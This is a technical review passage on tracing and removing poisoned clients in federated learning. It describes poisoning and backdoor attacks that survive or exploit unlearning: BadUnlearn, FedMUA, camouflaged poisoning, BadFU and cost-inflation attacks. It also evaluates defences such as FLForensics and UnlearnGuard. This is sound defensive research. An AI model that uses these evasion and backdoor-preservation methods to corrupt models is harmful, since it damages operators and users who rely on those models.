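FLForensics, the tracing method of Jia and colleagues, starts after the model is in use, when someone has found an input x that the model wrongly assigns to label y. During training, the server saves the shared model and all clients' updates every ten rounds. It then calculates a score for each client:

s_i = −Σ_t η_t ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t)·g_i^t

The sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part, and g_i^t is the client's trained model minus the model it received. The score estimates how much the client's updates lowered the loss for the wrong answer, so a high score means the updates pushed the model towards that answer.

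An honest client with many examples of label y also gets a high score, because its updates make the model more likely to give that label to any input. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′, using the same label and an unrelated input, such as an image of random pixels. Attackers should have a high s and a low s′, while these honest clients should have high values for both.

The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores and treats every group with a positive average s as suspect. It flags a suspect group as attackers if the group's ratio s′/s is no higher than the ratio for all suspect groups together. Suppose two suspect groups of equal size have average scores (s, s′) of (10, 1) and (8, 8). Their ratios are 0.1 and 1, and the combined ratio is 9/18 = 0.5, so the server flags only the first group.

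The table compares the two methods on the simple backdoor, with a fifth of the clients malicious.

| Data | FLDetector: honest clients accused | FLDetector: attackers missed | FLForensics: honest clients accused | FLForensics: attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3.8% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing | 13.8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Small photographs | 53.8% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Fruit pictures | 43.8% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
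| Tweets | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5% | 0% |

Across all three attacks tested, FLForensics wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of attackers. Its records took up 3 to 22 GB. For the photographs, it still classified 97% of clients correctly when the server saved records from 10 rounds instead of 150. A server that already keeps full records for FedRecover would need no additional records to use FLForensics.

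FLForensics has an advantage over FLDetector because it starts with an example of the attack. FLForensics does not work for untargeted poisoning, where a misclassified input has no special connection to the attackers. If an attacker has planted several backdoors through different clients, tracing one error may reveal only some of those clients.

The accusation rule also always selects someone when there is a suspect group, because at least one group's ratio must be at or below the combined ratio. An ordinary mistake could therefore lead the server to accuse honest clients. Jia and colleagues propose a check that treats the error as ordinary if s and s′ are similar in every suspect group. It correctly classified 48 of 50 attacked inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes.

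Attackers could evade tracing by poisoning only some rounds, but in the tests this weakened the attack. When each attacker had a 20% chance of poisoning a given round, FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers, but the backdoor worked on only 20% of target inputs.

### Changing the affected input

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces an error in a centrally trained model to individual training examples. It uses the influence function, which multiplies the gradients of the training example and the affected input by the inverse Hessian. The influence function alone often fails to identify poisoned examples in neural networks.

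Δ-Influence instead measures how much each training example's influence on an affected input changes when that input is altered. It gives the input a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it. This breaks the connection to the poison, so the influence of poisoned examples drops sharply, while that of clean examples usually changes little. The influence of some clean examples also drops by chance, so the method repeats the test with several alterations and flags an example only if its influence drops by more than a set amount in nearly all of them.

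The method needs the trained model, all the training data and just one affected input, but no stored updates. Li and colleagues tested it with 125 to 500 poisoned photographs among 50,000, using two kinds of trigger and a targeted attack with correct labels. Removing the examples it flagged worked better than removing those flagged by five other detectors.

In federated learning, the clients would have to calculate the influence of their own examples, so an attacker could report false values. FLForensics avoids this by using the updates that clients have already sent. Its second score and the altered inputs are both used to compare the suspicious error with a case in which the attack should have no effect.

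### Removing honest clients by mistake

Excluding more suspects is not always safer, because each honest client removed increases the weight of the attackers who remain. If a detector flags half of the attackers and half of the honest clients, removing them leaves the malicious share unchanged. In the photograph test above, removing the clients FLDetector flagged would leave 17 attackers and 37 honest clients, raising the malicious share from 20% to 31%. In the tweet test, it would leave 20 attackers and two honest clients.

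False accusations also make up a larger share of all accusations when attackers are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 clients are malicious and a detector wrongly accuses 3.8% of the honest ones. Even if it finds all ten attackers, it will also accuse about 38 honest clients.

The damage from a false accusation depends partly on the removal method. Li and colleagues found that SSD and SCRUB lost a lot of accuracy when the list included many clean examples, while retraining and fine-tuning lost little. In Cao and colleagues' tests, FedRecover also stayed close to retraining when the server wrongly excluded up to half of the honest clients. But the clients' data overlapped heavily, so the remaining clients could supply most of the data the model needed.

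Clients with unusual data are more easily mistaken for attackers, and they are also harder to replace. When Jia and colleagues used only the first score on the photographs, the server flagged 11–13% of the honest clients, because those with many examples of the target label looked like attackers. The server flagged no honest clients when it used both scores.

Overall accuracy may not reveal what the model loses when a contributor is removed. Suppose only one hospital has treated a rare disease that accounts for 0.5% of all cases. Removing that hospital could leave the model wrong about every patient with the disease, but this would raise the overall error rate by at most half a percentage point. An operator should therefore check accuracy on a suspect's kind of data before removing the suspect, although in federated learning the suspect may be the only source of such data.

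## Can attackers exploit the removal process?

Most repair methods require new updates from the retained clients, and any undetected attackers among them can send harmful ones. If clients can also ask the server to delete their data, an attacker can use those requests to change the model. In simulations, researchers have used these two kinds of attack to keep a model poisoned, to poison one that seemed clean, and to make removal much slower.

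### Interference during recovery

BadUnlearn, an attack by Wang and colleagues, is designed to make the recovered model resemble the poisoned one it is meant to replace. It requires the attacker to still control some retained clients. These clients can behave honestly throughout training and attack only once recovery begins, so a detector that examined the training rounds would find no evidence against them.

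In the main test on handwritten digits, 20 of 100 clients attacked during training, and the server removed them all. Sixteen of the remaining 80 then attacked during recovery. The table shows test error rates when the first 20 used the Trim attack.

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no further attack | FedRecover, Trim attack again | FedRecover, BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
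| Median | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

BadUnlearn cancelled nearly all the benefit of recovery, while repeating the Trim attack did little harm. One likely reason is that BadUnlearn pushes the model towards the same point every time, so its effects add up. FedRecover also uses each exact update from a client to estimate that client's updates in later rounds, so a false update can do damage long after the client sent it.

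When attackers planted a backdoor during training, BadUnlearn kept it working on 98% of triggered inputs under FedAvg. The test error rate was only 0.04, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. Under the median and the trimmed mean, the backdoor worked on 2–3% of triggered inputs, but it had already failed under those rules during training, so BadUnlearn had little to preserve.

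The attacker needs little information. Error rates were almost the same as in the table when the attacker knew only its own clients' updates and not the aggregation rule. Recovery can even make the model less accurate. With FLAME, an aggregation rule that tries to filter out malicious updates, the error rate rose from 0.06 in the poisoned model to 0.21 in the recovered one.

BadUnlearn also produced an error rate of 0.25 with FATS, the exact unlearning method that rarely samples each client. This is consistent with the proof for FATS, which shows that the method gives the same result as retraining with the same retained clients, including any hidden attackers. Retraining from scratch would also let those attackers take part in every round, but Wang and colleagues did not test BadUnlearn against it.

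### UnlearnGuard

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called UnlearnGuard, which estimates updates from saved records, as FedRecover does. After the first five rounds, the server asks a client for an exact update only if its own estimate fails a test, rather than on a fixed schedule as in FedRecover.

The distance version compares the estimate ĝ_t with the updates ḡ that the same client sent in round t and the r rounds before it, with r = 5 by default. The server accepts the estimate if

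max_a ‖ĝ_t − ḡ_a‖ ≤ max_{a,b} ‖ḡ_a − ḡ_b‖

where a and b range over those rounds. The estimate must be no further from any saved update than the saved updates are from each other. With a single parameter, this means it must lie between the lowest and highest saved values. If those are 1.0 and 1.5, the server accepts 1.4 and rejects 1.6.

UnlearnGuard's test checks the server's estimates of client updates but doesn't check the updates clients send. When an estimate fails, the server uses whatever the client sends, which may be malicious. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from requesting updates less often. FedRecover schedules 222 exact updates per client in a run of this length, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many UnlearnGuard requested.

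The test can also reject correct estimates, because the saved updates come from the poisoned run. In the one-parameter example, long training with the attacker settles at 4, where the first honest client's gradient is 4 in every round. At the clean value of 1, the correct estimate of that client's gradient is 1, which the test would reject. Real updates vary more from round to round, so the accepted range is wider, but a damaging attack could still leave correct estimates outside it.

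The direction version uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The printed condition for accepting an estimate is

max_a cos(ĝ_t, ḡ_a) ≤ max_{a,b} cos(ḡ_a, ḡ_b)

This condition can never reject anything. The right side is always 1, because it includes the case a = b, which compares an update with itself, and no cosine is larger than 1. Requiring a and b to differ would not fix this, because the condition would then reject estimates for being too similar to the saved updates. If the highest similarity between saved updates were 0.9, an estimate with a similarity of 0.95 would fail and one pointing the opposite way would pass. Replacing both maximums with minimums and reversing the inequality would match the intended purpose.

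After accepting an estimate, the direction version rescales it to the median length of the recent saved updates:

ĝ_t ← (ĝ_t/‖ĝ_t‖) · median(‖ḡ_{t−r}‖, ..., ‖ḡ_t‖)

If the code followed the printed condition, the server would never contact clients after the fifth round, which would block BadUnlearn almost completely. The estimates would have to stay accurate for 1,995 rounds without correction. When Cao and colleagues left periodic correction out of FedRecover, the error rate on digits rose to 37%. Either the rescaling prevents such errors from growing, or the code uses a different condition.

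Both versions worked well in the experiments. Under BadUnlearn, the error rates in the three settings of the table above were 0.07, 0.14 and 0.14 with the distance version and 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06 with the direction version. Backdoor success was at most 1%. An attacker that knew the tests did little better, with error rates of up to 0.16 with the distance version and 0.08 with the direction version. However, all these results come from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is among the easiest image data sets.

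### What UnlearnGuard's bound assumes

Wang and colleagues describe UnlearnGuard as provably robust, but their theorem gives the same limit on the distance to the retrained model as FedRecover's theorem and has the same main weaknesses. It requires strongly convex losses, which rules out the neural network in the experiments, and its proof covers only averaging, not the median or the trimmed mean.

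The theorem also assumes that the server detected every malicious client during training. BadUnlearn depends on clients the server missed, so the theorem does not cover the attack UnlearnGuard is meant to stop. The part of the proof about exact updates assumes that every client sends its true gradient. Neither test affects the size of the bound. The evidence for UnlearnGuard therefore comes from the experiments on digits.

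### Deletion requests that target someone else

An attacker can also misuse the right to have data deleted. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that aims to change the model's answer for one chosen person. In its example, a group of banks shares a credit model, and one bank makes the model give another bank's customer a low rating.

The attack assumes that the malicious client knows the target's record, is allowed to request deletions, and calculates the resulting update itself. The client's requests make the server remove more than the client contributed, including information needed for a correct output on the target's record.

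Chen and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 80% of the time with two malicious clients and a malicious request rate of 0.3%. In tests with FedEraser on clients with similar data, it succeeded 75% to 95% of the time on shopping records, digits and small photographs. Ordinary deletion requests caused the same kind of error in at most 5% of cases. Overall accuracy fell by about two points at most, so the operator would probably not notice. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum (which selects the single update closest to the others) gave little protection.

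The attack was weaker when clients' data differed, succeeding 45–50% of the time on digits. Its success rate also fell as honest clients joined and diluted the two attackers' influence.

The defence relies on the observation that the malicious clients sent unusually large updates in the early rounds of removal. The server compares the lengths of all updates using the interquartile range, the distance between the lower quartile Q₁ and the upper quartile Q₃. It multiplies any update it flags by a factor λ, such as 0.1. The usual form of this rule flags values above

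Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

If the quartiles are 1.0 and 1.4, the limit is 2.0, and an update of length 3 shrinks to 0.3. Chen and colleagues describe the limit as the upper quartile, which would flag about a quarter of clients in every round even if all were honest.

With λ = 0.1, the attack still succeeded in 35% of cases on shopping records, 15% on digits and 58% on photographs. Two existing defences did worse. Training on adversarial examples left a success rate of 65%, and an anomaly detector lowered success by only 20% on average. None of these tests involved an attacker that deliberately kept its updates small.

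### Deletions that activate hidden poison

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes camouflaged poisoning, in which the attacker contributes harmful examples together with others that cancel their effect. The trained model behaves normally until the operator deletes the cancelling examples at the attacker's request, so the attacker can choose when the poison takes effect.

The one-parameter model shows why even perfect removal doesn't help. Suppose two honest clients contribute c = 0 and c = 2, and an attacker adds a poisoned contribution with c = 10 and a camouflage contribution with c = −8. Training settles at the average of all four, which is 1, the same value the honest clients alone would produce. Deleting the camouflage contribution and retraining moves the model to 4.

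Di and colleagues studied models trained in one place and tried to make each one misclassify a particular picture. They assumed the attacker knew the type of model and could compute its gradients. In the main version, the altered pictures kept their correct labels and looked almost unchanged. A simpler version, which works only when there are two categories, gave the camouflage pictures false labels. On small photographs, the camouflage hid a working poison at least 70% of the time for four types of network and about 30% for two others.

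*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to backdoors in federated learning. One of five clients was malicious, and its backdoor examples made up less than 1.7% of all the training data. The table shows attack success rates before and after the server deleted the camouflage.

| Images and network | Before deletion | After retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 24.1% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
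| Digits, LeNet-5 | 19.9% | 92.0% | 68.6% |
| Small photographs, ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| Small photographs, VGG-16 | 11.3% | 91.0% | 49.2% |

Exact removal activated the backdoor more strongly than approximate removal because it eliminated all of the camouflage. In a separate test on photographs, removal with SIFU raised the backdoor's success rate from 14.7% to 85.6%. Median and trimmed-mean aggregation kept the success rate below 8% during training, but it rose to 77–96% after the deletion. Deleting an honest client's data did not activate the backdoor.

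Lu and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches a trained model for possible triggers. It did not flag the attacker's target category. But it also missed an ordinary backdoor and wrongly flagged a clean model, so its failure shows little about how well the camouflage worked.

### Attacks on the cost of removal

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, describe an attack that leaves the model's accuracy alone and aims to make removal expensive. It targets the certified method of Guo and colleagues, which retrains the model once the bound on the accumulated error of its quick corrections exceeds

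σε/√(2 ln(3/(2δ)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the loss before training. Each removal adds an amount proportional to

‖X‖ · ‖Δw‖ · ‖XΔw‖

where X contains the remaining examples and Δw is the correction to the parameters. Since Δw appears twice, a correction three times as long in the same direction uses nine times as much of the error budget.

The attacker contributes slightly altered examples whose removal requires large corrections to the model, then asks for their deletion one at a time. The table shows how many requests the operator could handle before it had to retrain the model.

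| Data | Ordinary examples | Attacker's examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| Two digits | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
| Clothing | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Movement sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

Retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick correction. In the two-digit test, the attack therefore made the average request take about 13 times as long. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had similar data instead of the real training data.

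Stronger regularisation and more noise make retraining less frequent. With both set high, the operator could handle 512 malicious requests before retraining, but accuracy was 92%, compared with about 95% in the table's two-digit test. The operator could instead reject examples with unusually large influence, though Marchant and colleagues point out that some of these are honest. A method with a fixed running time would avoid the delay but might not remove the data properly.

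These tests used linear models trained in one place. The federated methods FATS and Exact-Fun could be open to similar attacks, because the amount of work they need to remove a client also depends on which client it is.

### Comparing the safeguards

The operator can decide who may start a removal. *FedUP* lets only the server do so, after it detects malicious clients. This blocks attacks that rely on clients' deletion requests, but not BadUnlearn, which begins after the server has decided to act. Attackers could also get themselves detected one after another to keep the server busy. *FedUP* therefore sets a minimum number of rounds between removals, such as ten, and removes all clients detected during that interval together. Recovery took one to three rounds in tests, so with a ten-round interval the system would spend at most about a third of its time recovering. A longer interval saves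 more work but leaves known poison in the model for longer.

An operator can't simply refuse deletion requests made under privacy law. The European regulation requires erasure "without undue delay", which also limits how long an operator can hold requests to process them together. Checking each request has worked poorly, even when the operator can see the data. In *Unlearn and Burn* (2024), requests to delete data that had never been in the training set reduced accuracy on small photographs to 3.6% when the removal method was gradient ascent. Checks could not catch these requests without also obstructing legitimate ones. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack whose requests name only unaltered data, so a filter has nothing abnormal to detect. Checking is even harder for a federated server, which doesn't see the data.

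Limiting what a request can specify may work better. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that people who want a language model to forget something should supply only a name and let the provider decide what to remove. A federated server lacks the data to make that choice, but it could use its own records to remove everything the client contributed. This would delete the poison along with the camouflage and prevent the client from reporting a false correction. It would not help if the poison and the camouflage came from different clients.

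Keeping a robust aggregation rule on during recovery has little downside, but the evidence that it helps is weak. The median and the trimmed mean did not stop BadUnlearn from preserving the damage from the Trim attack, and they failed against FedMUA and BadFU. They kept backdoor success low in the BadUnlearn tests, but mainly because they had already blocked the backdoor during training.

When the server relies less on clients, hidden attackers have fewer chances to interfere, and UnlearnGuard's results suggest this can work. But the server then depends more on its own estimates, which become less accurate without fresh updates. Subtraction followed by distillation needs no client updates during the repair, but it requires appropriate inputs and is not suited to untargeted attacks.

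The server should also keep looking for attackers during recovery, since clients that were dormant in training reveal themselves only then. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it. If the server finds new attackers, it may have to restart recovery, so it should keep its records of the poisoned training run until it has tested the repaired model.
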